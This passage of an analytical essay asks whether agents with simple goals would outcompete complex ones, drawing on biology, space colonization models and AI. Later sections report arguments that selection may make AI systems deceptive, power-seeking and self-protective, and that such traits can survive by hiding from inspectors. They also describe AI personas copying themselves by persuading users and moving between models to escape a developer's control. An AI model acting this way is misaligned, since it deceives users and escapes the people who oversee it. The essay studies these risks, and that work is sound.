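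A single origin also doesn't prove that the valley was hard to cross. *Breath-giving cooperation* considers that complex cells may have evolved several times and all but one lineage failed, perhaps because the first successful eukaryotes prevented later ones from establishing themselves. But the paper adds that such lineages should have left some trace among living organisms, and none is known.

### A limit on longer proteins

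Muro, Ballesteros and colleagues (2025) proposed a different barrier, the difficulty of finding new proteins rather than of powering them. In *The emergence of eukaryotes as an evolutionary algorithmic phase transition*, they compared gene and protein lengths in 6,519 species. In bacteria and archaea, species with longer genes also have longer proteins, since three letters of DNA encode each unit of protein. Once the average gene reaches about 1,500 letters, average protein length levels off at about 500 units. Beyond that point, nearly all the extra gene length is DNA that doesn't encode protein.

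Muro and colleagues infer that evolution reached a point where longer useful proteins had become too hard to find. Eukaryotes got past this point by using non-coding DNA to control genes and to make several proteins from one gene. They calculate from their model of gene growth that genes first reached the critical length about 2.6 billion years ago, within the range of other estimates for the origin of eukaryotes.

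Muro and colleagues measure the difficulty of the search by dividing the time evolution took to reach a given average gene length by that length. This measure peaks near 1,500 letters, but the peak by itself is weak evidence of a hard search. If gene length grows exponentially, time divided by length always peaks when genes reach e (about 2.72) times their original length, whatever made them grow. They estimate the original length at 554 letters, and 2.72 × 554 is about 1,500. It is more striking that the peak matches the length at which proteins stop growing. But the estimate of 554 letters comes from fitting the same model to genes from living species, and they acknowledge that they are reconstructing history from its "photo finish".

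*Beyond gene length* (2026) adds that genes kept dividing into more coding pieces after protein length levelled off. Cells can combine these pieces in different ways. The number of pieces also stopped increasing, at about ten per gene. This supports the idea that complexity grew by a new route, but it doesn't show that the old route had become impossible.

### What success says about a design

If Lane and Martin are right, bacteria are a successful simple design that small changes couldn't turn into a complex one. If Lynch and Marinov are right instead, a lack of energy didn't keep bacteria simple, and complex cells may have been rare for other reasons. Either way, bacteria staying simple doesn't show that simplicity was the best possible design for them.

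Complex designs can be stuck in the same way. In the human eye, nerve fibres run across the front of the retina and leave through a hole in it, causing a blind spot. An octopus's nerve fibres run behind the retina, so it has no blind spot. Small mutations that gradually turned the human retina round would probably damage sight long before they improved it. A simpler competitor could likewise be far better than a complex organism and still be out of reach. Miconi feared this when he imagined a devastatingly efficient bacterium one unlucky step away.

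The absence of a better design is stronger evidence that none exists when the valley is narrow and the population is large. On the figures used earlier, a trillion bacteria would find a two-mutation improvement within about a thousand generations. If no such improvement has appeared in a common bacterial species, it probably doesn't exist under the conditions where that species lives. A million large animals would need about a billion generations for the same search, so the fact that no simpler or more complex elephant has appeared is very little evidence against either design. Neither population could find a design that needed ten harmful steps first, although an engineer who could change all the parts at once might.

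## Would agents with simple goals outcompete agents with complex goals?

Pumps, retinas and membranes are all machinery, but most writers who fear that simple agents will dominate the future are more worried about agents with simple goals, which put all their resources into growth.

### Who expects simple winners

One source of the fear is artificial life, the study of computer programs that evolve. Trivial strategies often took over early artificial worlds, and programmers had to keep adding rules to get anything richer to evolve. In the late 1990s, some futurists concluded that any new evolving system, including a future society of artificial minds, would probably be dominated by a simple strategy until a form of reproduction arose that rewarded innovation and could preserve itself. This argument doesn't separate simple goals from simple machinery, since a trivial program has both. The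 lesson also doesn't hold for every artificial world, because programs in one called Avida later became complex when complexity was rewarded.

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson raised a similar fear with a model of space colonization. Colonists land at a star, grow their colony, and launch "seeds" towards other stars. Nobody can enforce property rights over empty star systems, so whoever lands first keeps them. Colonists' values vary or can change, and each colony makes its own decisions. Eventually, the frontier contains only the descendants of colonists who did whatever it took to stay there.

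At the very front, only one of a colony's seeds survives, on average, to found another colony. If more survived, some colonies could pull ahead by launching earlier or aiming further, despite the extra losses, and their descendants would form the new front. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks.

These colonists effectively have one goal, but they need good machinery. Suppose that one plain seed in a trillion survives a journey, and that every light-year is equally dangerous. A seed twice as tough faces half the danger, so one in a million survives, which is a million times the rate for plain seeds. In two cases that Hanson analyses, colonists who want to keep up with the frontier do best to stay at home until growth there slows down, rather than rush outwards at once.

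Bostrom worries about the fate of "eudaemonic" agents, which are conscious and do some things for their own sake. In one of his scenarios, the fittest way to live is non-stop drudgery that improves the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. He argues that people today don't have as many offspring as they could, because their desires evolved in different circumstances. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as he could, and very few men do. Human minds copied onto computers could reproduce almost instantly and double their population within days, so selection could quickly favor those that want to reproduce as much as they can.

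In *Technology will destroy human nature*, Kaj Sotala uses Spiegelman's shrunken RNA as a model for what such minds might become. Sotala argues that human traits survive because bodies, brains and surroundings constrain what people can be. In Sotala's view, as technology loosens these constraints, minds that shed the traits they no longer need will outcompete the rest. Some of these minds might hand so many mental tasks to outside programs that they would no longer be conscious.

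Andrés Gómez-Emilsson's *The Universal Plot* (2017) defines "pure replicator" more narrowly. For minds, it means an intelligence that doesn't care how good or bad its own or anyone else's experiences feel, and that puts everything into surviving and reproducing. Its main advantage is that it doesn't have to devote anything to making the world better.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, describes "locust-like" values. A locust wants to expand and consume resources as fast as possible, and has no further use for what it gains. Carlsmith expects the most worrying locusts to be extremely intelligent, because they would have to build spaceships, solve new problems and perhaps fight clever rivals. He allows that a mindless blight could also spread in some circumstances.

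| Source | Expected winner | Goals | Machinery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Colonists who stay at the frontier | Simple in effect | Complex |
| Bostrom | Tireless workers or colonies of mental modules | Simple | Complex |
| *Technology will destroy human nature* | Minds that have shed human traits | Simple | Perhaps simpler minds that use outside programs |
| Gómez-Emilsson | Pure replicators | Simple | Intelligent, otherwise unspecified |
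| Carlsmith | Locusts | Simple | Usually complex |

A simple goal isn't enough to win, though, because the pure replicator's supposed advantage comes from spending resources only on growth, which not every simple goal requires. Sotala also imagines people who reprogram their brains to be perfectly satisfied and then do almost nothing. Few goals are simpler, but these people would fall behind almost anyone who kept working. An AI that wanted only paperclips would have a simple goal too, but at some point it would have to stop expanding and make paperclips.

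### How much a small diversion matters

Suppose that two agents can each grow at 5% a year if they reinvest all their income. One does so. The other spends a tenth of its income on other aims and grows at 4.5%. By the selection equation, the log of the ratio between them rises by 0.005 a year. If they start out equal and grow continuously, the ratio after 1,000 years is

e^(0.005 × 1,000) = e^5 ≈ 148

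The second agent then holds less than 1% of the total. (If growth compounds once a year instead, the ratio is about 118.) Pure replicators that start with 1% of all resources would reach half after about 920 years.

But over the same 1,000 years, the slower agent would have grown to about 35 billion billion times its original size. Bostrom notes that even a civilisation expanding in all directions at the speed of light would gain resources only at a rate proportional to the square of time, which is eventually far slower than exponential growth. Both agents would therefore probably run into limits much sooner. If exponential growth lasted only 200 years, the faster agent would be 2.7 times as large as the agent with other aims, which would still hold 27% of the total.

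### Copying the winner's strategy

The main reply is that an agent with complex goals can reinvest everything at first, as a pure replicator does, and pursue its other aims once the growth is over. At 5% a year, one unit of resources grows to about 148 units in a century, so a patient agent also gets far more of what it wants by waiting.

This reply takes its name from strategy-stealing arguments in game theory. In some symmetrical games where an extra move never hurts, the second player can't have a guaranteed winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Paul Christiano, 2019) applies the idea to competition between humans and AI systems that don't share their goals. Christiano assumes that for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the distant future, a group of humans with similar resources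 has a comparable one. The humans' strategy would give them about as much influence, which they could later use for whatever they wanted.

If the assumption holds, each group's starting share of resources matters a great deal. Suppose that agents with complex goals hold 99% of all resources and pure replicators hold 1%. The agents with complex goals can divide into 99 parts, each copying the pure replicators' strategy, and expect to end up with about 99% of everything.

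Complex goals also need to be easy to carry. A probe that could settle a distant galaxy and copy itself would need a huge amount of technical knowledge and astronomical data. Instructions about what to do after colonisation might add a billionth to this information. If they slowed the probe by a trillionth, it would fall a hundredth of a light-year behind over 10 billion light-years. If the faster of two civilisations started 10 light-years behind the other, it would have to travel about 10 trillion light-years to catch up. The expansion of the universe puts galaxies that far away permanently out of reach.

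Christiano offers the assumption as an unproven premise for other arguments and accepts that it can fail. Its critics have found several ways it can fail.

### Goals that can't wait

An agent that wants to feed hungry people or prevent suffering this century can't postpone the spending. How far it falls behind depends on whether the spending grows with its wealth. Suppose it starts with 100 units, earns 5% a year and spends a fixed 0.5 units a year. After t years it has

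10 + 90 × e^(0.05t)

A pure replicator that starts with 100 units has 100 × e^(0.05t) units at time t. The first agent starts out growing at 4.5%, as in the earlier example, but it never falls below 90% of its rival's size. In effect, it has set aside 10 units whose income supports its other aim forever. An agent that keeps growing can therefore look after a fixed number of people without falling far behind, but if its goal always took a tenth of its income, it would fall further and further behind.

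A budget still leaves some weaknesses. Carlsmith notes that good values may require agents to protect frail biological humans, whom a rival could attack or threaten.

Christiano makes a similar argument about impatience. People who care less about the distant future will have less influence over it, but he thinks this gives more patient AI systems only a one-time advantage. Wei Dai replied in the comments that a one-time loss could still forfeit much of the future's potential value, and that people might have given the long term more weight if they had thought about it properly.

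Dai also doubted that people could copy strategies they could not understand. An AI assistant could help, but a rival could exploit any of the user's mistakes that the assistant deferred to. Christiano answers that the assistant should act on what the user would want after reflection, and should know as much as any rival about which resources will be useful. Such an assistant would remove the problem, but the dispute is partly about whether engineers can build one.

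Some agents also have principles that rule out a winning strategy. If the fastest way to grow involves lies, theft or the suffering of workers, an agent that objects to these things can't adopt the strategy now and make up for it later. Carlsmith adds that an agent that never considers whether its methods are harmful may gain an advantage over one that does, even if the unreflective agent would have regretted those methods had it thought about them.

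### Successors that drift

Postponing a goal works only if some agent still has the goal when the time comes to act on it. A postponed goal doesn't help an agent grow in the meantime, so selection doesn't preserve it, just as it doesn't preserve a bacterium's gene for digesting a rare food.

Computers can at least avoid random copying errors. Suppose an agent's goals take a billion bits to describe, and each bit has a one-in-a-billion chance of being copied wrongly. About 63% of copies would contain at least one error. If every new version instead took the majority value of each bit across three independent copies, an error would require at least two copies to be wrong at the same bit. The chance of any change over 1,000 generations would then be about three in a million.

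Bostrom accepts that methods like this could make copying errors negligible, but agents also change as they learn, grow up and acquire new abilities, and mental modules may behave unexpectedly when combined. He doubts that anyone could prevent all such changes without banning experimentation and creating a static society. As a partial remedy, he suggests that before making a change, an agent could give a trusted copy of itself the power to reverse it if the copy thought the change was for the worse.

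An agent with particular goals must spend resources and time checking that a promising new design shares them, while an agent that is content for any successor to have power can adopt the design at once. If checking uses a thousandth of the first agent's income, its growth falls from 5% to 4.995% a year. A rival that skips the checks would then gain a lead of only about 5% in 1,000 years, and would need 100,000 years to reach the 148-fold lead of the earlier example. A long delay before each upgrade could matter far more.

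Whether simple goals give agents an advantage is the main point in dispute between those who think agents' values will eventually stop affecting how well they compete and those who don't. If values do stop affecting competition, the goals agents have then could last indefinitely, because every agent would compete equally well and pass on its goals unchanged. Those who expect this argue that checking whether a successor shares its goals will take a tiny fraction of an advanced agent's resources, and that a hostile successor would be so harmful that any sensible agent would check. The first reliable method of checking would be hard to find, but later generations could inherit it.

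Their opponents reply that each new kind of mind may need a new method, so the effort required might never disappear. They expect careless agents to do best when new territory or technology becomes available, because whoever experiments first takes most of the gains. But an agent whose successors are nothing like it doesn't pass on its carelessness either, so selection may favour an intermediate degree of loyalty.

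So whether an agent's values affect how well it competes depends on whether methods for checking successors improve as fast as successors become harder to check. If they don't, agents with simple goals aren't safe from competition either. An AI that wants paperclips also has to make sure that its successors want paperclips, so it could lose to agents that don't care what their successors want. A simple goal helps here only if it is easier to verify than a complex one.

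### Races that destroy the prize

In a race for new galaxies, the fastest strategy might be to burn most of each galaxy's resources to reach the next one sooner. An agent that copied this strategy throughout the race would have nothing left for its other goals.

Carlsmith distinguishes a race between two agents that both want to use the galaxies for something from a race against a locust, which wants to consume them. In the first case, both agents lose from racing, so they have a reason to agree to slow down, and advanced agents may be good at making such agreements binding. A locust has no reason to agree, because consuming the galaxies is its goal. It also has no reason to agree to limit an arms race, because it wouldn't regard the weapons as a waste.

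The size of the speed gain matters a lot. Carlsmith imagines that burning a galaxy makes a locust 1% faster. If it started 10 light-years behind a slower rival, it would catch up after only about 1,000 light-years and could then reach every new star first. Carlsmith doesn't claim to know whether burning a galaxy could physically produce such a gain.

An agent with complex goals could also burn resources early and stop later. Burning a galaxy makes sense for it only while many other galaxies are left to win. If each colony founds ten more, the last generation makes up about 90% of all colonies, so an agent that burned every earlier colony would still keep most of what it had settled. If each colony founds only one more, as at the front of Hanson's wave, the last of 20 generations makes up only 5% of them. The locust's advantage therefore depends partly on how many generations the expansion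 takes.

### Defence and limits to growth

*Space races* contrasts Hanson's model, in which colonists make many short hops, with a model of long-range settlement that takes only a few generations. *Relativistic Colonization* reports Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg's argument that a single solar system has enough material and energy to send a probe directly to every galaxy within reach. Each probe would then multiply and settle the stars of its own galaxy. Selection would have few rounds to favour the fastest travellers between galaxies. But *Space races* cautions that the long-range plan isn't designed for maximum speed, so competition within the civilisation might lead it to adopt a different plan.

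Defence could also protect slower agents. If holding a galaxy is much easier than conquering it, locusts can win only the galaxies that nobody has settled yet. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the probability that defence has the advantage at about 80%, and so estimated that unrestrained locusts would destroy about 20% of the future's expected value. The 80% is a personal guess, and the 20% assumes that locusts ruin nothing if defence has the advantage and everything if it doesn't. Carlsmith is surprised by how confident people are about space warfare.

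The same commenter pointed out that strong defences might not help against vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the basic state of space that would destroy everything it reached. If a small group could trigger it, other agents would have to watch every part of the settled universe.

### Early coordination

Agents with complex goals might also change the rules of the competition before anyone wins. According to Hanson (2008), the personalities of our distant descendants will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. Biology offers little guidance about this because there is hardly any coordination in nature on a larger scale than genes within a body or animals within a group.

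Bostrom proposes a system of taxes and subsidies that would let agents with complex goals keep up. In the example with two growing agents, a 10% tax on the pure replicator's income would reduce its growth from 5% to 4.5%, the same as its rival's. Pure replicators could still do useful work, but the tax would prevent them from taking over. However, a neighbouring country without the tax would keep growing at 5%, so selection would continue between countries. Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton" could control evolution. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, though it needn't be a world government.

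He also considers what would happen if nobody created a singleton and war broke out. Unlike a contest between two species for one niche, the war would probably involve shifting alliances with both kinds of agent on each side, so the less efficient agents wouldn't necessarily die out. If agents could bind themselves permanently to an alliance, some of those with complex goals could bargain for protection and end up on the winning side. This would be a wasteful and risky way to reach the stable order that a singleton could have provided from the start.

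Carlsmith thinks that a singleton might have to limit reproduction, space travel, military power or new technology to stop locusts, and that the power to enforce these limits could produce tyranny or stagnation. He still concludes that the best futures would probably need a good deal of such control. Sotala's essay gives little argument for its prediction that all attempts at such control will fail.

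Real competition may also never produce a rival exactly like the locust. Carlsmith acknowledges this, and that he chose the locust because coordination can't deal with it. The strategy-stealing assumption is almost certainly false if it must hold against every conceivable set of values, but agents with complex goals need it to hold only against the rivals that actually appear.

### Which biological arguments apply to goals

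The argument from parasites' dependence on hosts is about what machinery an agent has, which we can't infer from its goal. A pure replicator with the machinery to mine its own materials, produce its own energy and design its own successors doesn't need agents with complex goals, so it could replace them and carry on.

Dependence matters more for minds that hand over their work to outside programs, as in Sotala's essay. A mind that no longer did its own arithmetic or planning would fail if the programs stopped, just as Spiegelman's RNA would have stopped replicating without its supply of enzyme. But these programs needn't have complex goals, or any goals, so an economy of them could be highly complex and still contain nobody with complex goals, such as a desire for music.

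A pure replicator might also depend on customers. Gómez-Emilsson is somewhat hopeful because much of today's economy sells good experiences, which gives businesses a reason to care about what people enjoy. This protects complex goals only as long as the people who have them can pay. Carlsmith gives the example of two unconscious agents, one that wants staples and one that wants paperclips, whose trade could flourish without any conscious customers.

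The evidence that complexity can be a net advantage applies more directly. Hosts in digital worlds gained machinery when it helped them escape parasites, and a pure replicator with intelligent rivals might likewise need better ways to predict and outwit them. That machinery might also make it conscious. Carlsmith leaves open whether every sufficiently intelligent agent that models itself would be conscious. If so, even a world of locusts would contain a great deal of experience, good or bad.

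Complex activities may also help growth. Animals use extravagant displays, such as a peacock's tail, as signals of quality that are hard to fake, and humans may use art and humour in the same way. Bostrom doubts that this would preserve such activities among advanced agents. Many displays exist to attract mates, which minds that copy themselves don't need. An auditor who could inspect a mind directly would also provide more reliable information than a display such as a poem, with fewer resources.

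A simple effective goal at one level can produce complex goals at another, as has happened with genes. Gómez-Emilsson describes genes as presumably pure replicators, yet some have spread through animals that love their children, make friends and think about philosophy. He regards these traits as side effects of the selection pressures that humans happened to face, and warns that future pressures may differ.

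## Does the argument change when agents are designed?

Engineers design machines and may one day design replicators, whereas nobody planned the selection pressures that gave humans friendship and philosophy. A designer doesn't have to work in small steps that each bring an advantage. In the earlier example of a cell with two pumps, losing both is an improvement, though losing only one is harmful. A population of 100 million would take about 10 million generations to cross that fitness valley by mutation, but an engineer who understood the cell could remove both pumps at once.

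This weakens the argument that if an all-conquering simple replicator were possible, evolution would have produced one by now. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that such a replicator is possible. If evolution would have had a 99% chance of finding it, its absence should cut that estimate to about 1%. If the design lies across a wide fitness valley and evolution had only a 1% chance of finding it, the estimate should fall only to 49.7%.

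Engineers have to search too. An engineer removing genes from a cell with 500 genes could choose from 124,750 pairs, or about 250 billion billion sets of ten. Without a theory that predicts which sets are worth trying, the engineer can test only a tiny fraction of them. The designers of the minimal cell deleted hundreds of genes, which no single mutation could have done, but the cell lost more than half its fitness. They wanted few genes rather than fast growth, so the result doesn't show how well engineers could do if they aimed for speed.

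### Are cells close to the best possible design?

A designer has more room to improve on cells if they are far from the best possible design. In online debates about nanotechnology, some people argue that bacteria are only locally optimal, because evolution takes whatever improvement is nearest. Their main example is DNA. They say that cells copy superfluous DNA every time they divide, that minor changes could make DNA store information at least ten times as densely, and that DNA is poorly protected against errors.

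The first two complaints are weak when applied to bacteria. Streamlined ocean bacteria carry very little useless DNA. As for density, a gene uses three letters, with 64 possible combinations, to specify one of 20 amino acids or a stop. This uses 6 bits where about 4.4 would be enough, so a perfect code would shorten genes by only about 27%. Storing ten times as much in the same space would take more than a minor change.

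The complaint about errors is stronger. Computers often use Hamming codes, which add check digits that let the machine find and correct a single error. If each digit has a 1% chance of going wrong, a message of four binary digits arrives damaged 3.9% of the time. Adding three check digits reduces that to 0.2%. A replicator with such a code could carry more information before it reached the error threshold, but it would also have more digits to copy. Cells already achieve low error rates with repair enzymes, so it isn't clear that they would gain much.

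People on the other side think that cells are close to physical limits. They describe cells as Pareto optimal, meaning that no change could improve one property, such as speed, without making another worse. Their best evidence is the physicist Jeremy England's 2013 calculation of the minimum heat that a replicator must give off. This minimum depends on how fast the replicator grows, how durable it is and how much disorder it removes from its materials. *E. coli* gives off less than six times the minimum. For a self-copying RNA molecule, England puts the minimum at about 7 kilocalories per mole, while the reaction that assembles the molecule releases about 10.

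Their opponents prefer to compare cells with the Landauer limit, the minimum heat that any device must release when it erases one bit of information. Copying counts as erasing because the new information replaces whatever was there before. The limit is

k × T × ln 2

where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. A cell releases almost 30 times this much energy when it splits one molecule of ATP, its usual fuel. Copying could therefore become at least ten times as efficient, in theory.

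Defenders of cells' efficiency reply that the Landauer limit ignores reliability. Heat jostles molecules, and the chance that this knocks a part out of place is roughly e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy that holds the part there. For an error rate of one in 100 million, E has to be about 18kT, or 27 times the Landauer limit. By this rough estimate, cells have little energy left to save. The estimate isn't a strict limit, because a slow enough machine might recover some of the energy.

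Even if the defenders are right about energy, they haven't shown that nothing could outcompete a bacterium. Heat isn't the same as growth rate, and saving energy helps a replicator grow faster only where energy is scarce. There, a sixfold gap leaves plenty of room for a rival, since a lasting 1% advantage is enough to take over a shared niche. England also notes that *E. coli* can grow in many environments, so we shouldn't expect it to be perfect in any one. A designer might build something better for a single environment by giving up that flexibility.

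The evidence from individual organs and enzymes is also inconclusive. People who trust evolution claim that its apparent mistakes usually turn out to be useful, and some include the human retina among them. Sceptics point to a key enzyme in photosynthesis that seems inefficient despite billions of years of strong selection. They also suspect that researchers are more likely to publish papers about superbly efficient mechanisms than about mediocre ones.

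### Self-replicating machines

"Grey goo" refers to hypothetical microscopic machines that build copies of themselves from ordinary matter until they have consumed all life on Earth. To do this, they would have to grow faster than living things in nearly every niche.

Self-copying machines built at the nanoscale would face several physical problems. They would need many moving parts, which stick together at this scale unless there is water between them. But a machine full of water is mostly limited to the kinds of chemistry that cells already do well, and its metal parts would corrode. Heat would also disturb a mechanical computer. One critic estimates that it would randomly move the rods in a well-known design by the engineer Eric Drexler by about 0.7 nanometres, roughly enough to cause errors. A machine that overcame all these problems would still have to outcompete *E. coli*, which can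 double in 20 minutes.

Supporters of nanomachines have answers to some of these points. For example, a machine might make its metal parts away from oxygen and then coat them. They also object that the critics' case needs nearly all of its claims to be true. Ten independent claims that were each 90% likely would have only a 35% chance of all being true. The critics can reply that the claims aren't independent. If life has already tried most of what chemistry allows at this scale, most alternatives will fail for that one reason.

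This dispute is about machines that work on different principles from living things. A modified organism avoids most of the physical objections because its chemistry already works. If existing viruses and predators couldn't exploit it, it could spread like an invasive species and do great damage within years. It would still grow poorly in some places and probably acquire new enemies eventually. Such an organism might be just as complex as its wild relatives, so its success wouldn't show that simple agents outcompete complex ones.

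Either kind of replicator could be a disaster for humans without displacing every microbe. Bacteria deep underground could survive a catastrophe that ended human life, just as many amphibian species have survived the fungus that drove others extinct.

### Would designed replicators evolve?

A designed replicator might be harmless at first and become dangerous through evolution. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, argues that copying and competition aren't enough to make this happen. He starts from Price's equation, which in its simplest form is

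change in a trait's average = covariance of the trait with relative fitness

Covariance measures how much two quantities vary together. Suppose half of a population has a gene and averages 1.1 offspring each, while the other half averages 0.9. If having the gene counts as 1 and lacking it as 0, the covariance between the gene and offspring number is 0.05, and the gene's share rises from 50% to 55%. If individuals hardly differ in a trait, or all leave nearly the same number of offspring, the covariance is close to zero and so is the change.

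Corporations differ a great deal, but they don't copy themselves accurately. A company's character comes largely from its leaders, who can't be copied into a spin-off. If each spin-off kept half of what made its parent distinctive, only about 6% would be left after four generations. By Yudkowsky's figures, a gene with a 3% advantage takes 768 generations to spread. Cells copy DNA accurately enough for the gene to last that long and for later genes to build on it.

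Bankruptcy removes bad companies, but it explains very little about the ones that remain. If one company in eight survives, selection has supplied three bits of information, enough to pick one option out of eight. If a company's organisation takes a thousand bits to describe, most of that information must have come from the people who designed it. A commenter on the essay pointed out that companies can also borrow successful ideas from one another without reproducing.

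Self-copying nanodevices would have the opposite problem of making copies that are too exact. Designers could encrypt the instructions so that changing a single bit would scramble all of them, and almost no copying error would be useful. Some assembly faults might still pass from one device to the next without changing the instructions. Yudkowsky imagines one that lets a device copy itself in 999.99999 seconds instead of 1,000.

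According to the selection equation, faulty devices that started as one in a million would need about two billion generations to reach half the population. If a single device weighed as much as a bacterium and the population doubled every generation, the devices would outweigh the Earth after about 132 generations, so they would run out of material long before selection had any visible effect. Evolution could continue after that only if old devices died often enough to make room for new ones, and very durable machines might hardly ever die.

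This is a reason to doubt that nanodevices would evolve, but it doesn't make them safe. Yudkowsky's greatest fear is that they could consume the whole Earth and then stay the same until the Sun died. A designed replicator could be a fast, simple copier from the start, whereas Spiegelman's RNA needed many rounds of selection to become one.

A commenter also replied that some dangerous changes don't need cumulative evolution. Suppose nanodevices keep copying themselves until a separate circuit stops them. If one device loses that circuit and its descendants inherit the loss, they will keep multiplying after all the others have stopped. A single round of selection is enough for this, and nothing new has to evolve.

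If each copy has a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing the circuit, the chance that at least one does is about 63% after a trillion copies, which takes only 40 doublings. A second stop circuit would help less than one might expect, because losing the first would do a device no harm. Devices with only one working circuit would go on multiplying, and any of them could then lose the other. Encryption would guard against this much better, provided the fault was in the instructions and not in the machinery that reads them.

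### Will selection make AI systems selfish?

In 2023, the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection will shape AI systems even if their makers don't intend it to. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich set out and dispute his argument in *The Selfish Machine?*. The argument relies on AI systems meeting Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: they differ from one another, some of the differences affect how widely people use and copy them, and new systems inherit features from old ones.

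Hendrycks expects competition to push companies and armed forces to hand more and more decisions to whichever systems get the best results. A system told never to break the law has fewer options than one that only has to avoid getting caught, so the second will sometimes do better. Software can also go through many generations quickly. Hendrycks concludes that the most successful systems will tend to deceive people, seek power and protect themselves.

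He calls such systems selfish because they spread at the expense of others, whether or not they have selfish intentions. In that respect they resemble pure replicators, but they aren't simple in any other way, since he expects them to be more intelligent than humans.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems may meet Lewontin's conditions, but they point out that dogs meet them too. Breeders have selected many dogs for obedience and low aggression, and an animal that attacks people often dies without leaving offspring. Blind selection tends to favour selfishness, but breeders can select against it. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction, and people still decide which AI systems to develop, copy and release. Human control doesn't guarantee safety, because breeders have also produced fighting dogs, and an army might want a lethal AI.

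They also object that AI development lacks much of what shapes biological evolution. Engineers often make large changes on purpose, whereas mutations are mostly small and random. Developers also borrow ideas from rivals, so a new system can inherit features from many sources instead of one or two parents.

Competition could still force developers to release systems they would rather hold back. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition has often made dangerous technologies safer. Airlines compete partly on safety, because passengers avoid those that seem dangerous. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed serious security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Strict regulation has also helped make nuclear power safer.

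They admit that AI may be harder to control than aircraft. It has many more uses, so regulators have more kinds of failure to anticipate, and engineers often can't tell why a system behaves as it does. But farmers bred crops for thousands of years without understanding genes, and their selection wasn't blind, even though some of the crops went wrong, including potatoes that turned poisonous.

How well domestication works depends on how often people detect the trait they want to remove. Suppose that a selfish trait makes customers adopt a system 5% more with each round of releases, and that inspectors withdraw a share d of the systems that have it. The trait spreads only if

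1.05 × (1 − d) > 1

so inspectors can stop it by catching more than about 4.8% of these systems each time. If the trait raised adoption by 50%, they would have to catch more than a third.

A clever system might hide its selfishness from inspectors. Boudry and Friederich answer that a system with a motive to hide its selfishness must already be selfish, so hiding can't explain where selfishness comes from. They also see no compelling reason to expect selfishness to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. But selection can favour hidden traits even if no system plans to hide them. If inspectors remove the selfish systems they detect, the ones that remain will be hard to detect. The dispute therefore depends on how good the inspections are, which we can't learn from the comparison with dogs.

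Like Hendrycks, Boudry and Friederich expect that selection would favour the dangerous traits he describes if AI systems copied themselves without human supervision and competed for computing power and money. They compare this to domestic animals going feral. They add that very intelligent systems might plan their successors rather than leave their evolution to chance. The result would then depend on those systems' goals and whether they could check that their successors shared them.

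### Personas that run on other people's models

Some AI agents already have small, easily copied identities. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes agents that run on OpenClaw, a freely available program. Text files define each agent's personality and store its memory, and a large language model generates what the agent says and does.

*Personality Self-Replicators* (eggsyntax, 2026) warns that such agents could copy themselves and spread. The files that make one agent different from another take up about 50 kilobytes, while a large model can take up a terabyte, 20 million times as much. The files are therefore much easier to copy than the model, but they can't do anything without a model.

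This makes the agents much like viruses, which have short genomes because cells supply the ribosomes. eggsyntax compares the agents to computer viruses and expects them to be a nuisance and enable fraud rather than threaten civilisation. In March 2026, the essay described their spread as a likely problem that had not yet begun.

An earlier kind of persona shows how much such replicators depend on their hosts. In 2025, characters that had emerged in conversations with OpenAI's model GPT-4o spread by persuading users to share the text that brought them out. According to the forum post *Persona self-replication experiment* (2026), OpenAI first trained its models not to support these characters, then redirected suspicious conversations to another model, and finally removed GPT-4o from its chat service. The text is still available, but it usually does not reproduce the same character in other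 models.

According to the post, this happened partly because OpenAI had complete control over the model and partly because no other developer offered the characters a refuge. A parasite that can use several hosts is less affected by losing one. eggsyntax notes that agents defined by text files can switch to another company's model, and expects downloadable models to become good enough to run them. The forum post also reports a laboratory test in which a persona transferred fairly faithfully to a different model with technical help.

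The biological models of hosts and parasites only partly apply to language models and their personas. In the biological models, parasites use up their hosts or take the space hosts need, and become rarer when hosts do. A language model doesn't become scarce because many personas use it. Its survival depends on whether people keep running it, and they may do so for reasons unrelated to the personas.

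If self-copying agents started to spread, they could evolve as their files changed. An agent could also rewrite its own files deliberately, which a virus can't do with its genome. Half-hearted attempts to suppress the agents might leave only the hardest to stop, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

### Which biological conclusions still hold

The selection equation holds for designed agents as well as evolved ones because it depends only on growth rates. In both cases, an extra part helps an agent compete only if it adds more to growth than it takes away. A designer who removes every nonessential part may get a slower replicator, as happened with the minimal cell.

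The dependence argument holds for any replicator, evolved or designed, that lacks essential machinery. *Vidania* is very unlikely to regain the hundreds of genes it would need to live outside an insect, because it has no source of new genes and selection favors only changes that help immediately. An engineer could in principle give a dependent replicator everything it needed at once, but the replicator would then be more complex and could no longer rely on its host for most functions.

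The evidence from life's history is the least useful for predicting what designers could build. Bacteria and trees haven't replaced each other, but both are designs that evolution could reach. We can infer little from this about a replicator that is many harmful steps away from anything alive.

Design could also help complex agents suppress simple ones. In *Echoes of the Invincible*, Smigrodzki (2013) expects that replicators that can evolve will beat those that can't if the two start out roughly equal. But he imagines an exception, an advanced AI that makes exact copies of itself and settles every planet where life could arise. Microbes there would have to evolve for hundreds of millions of years before they could threaten the AI, and an occasional well-aimed asteroid would be enough to set them back. The AI could also resist infection by switching between bodies with different chemistry,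 because a microbe's small genome can equip it to attack only a few kinds of target. Smigrodzki simply assumes that the AI's goals would stay the same throughout.
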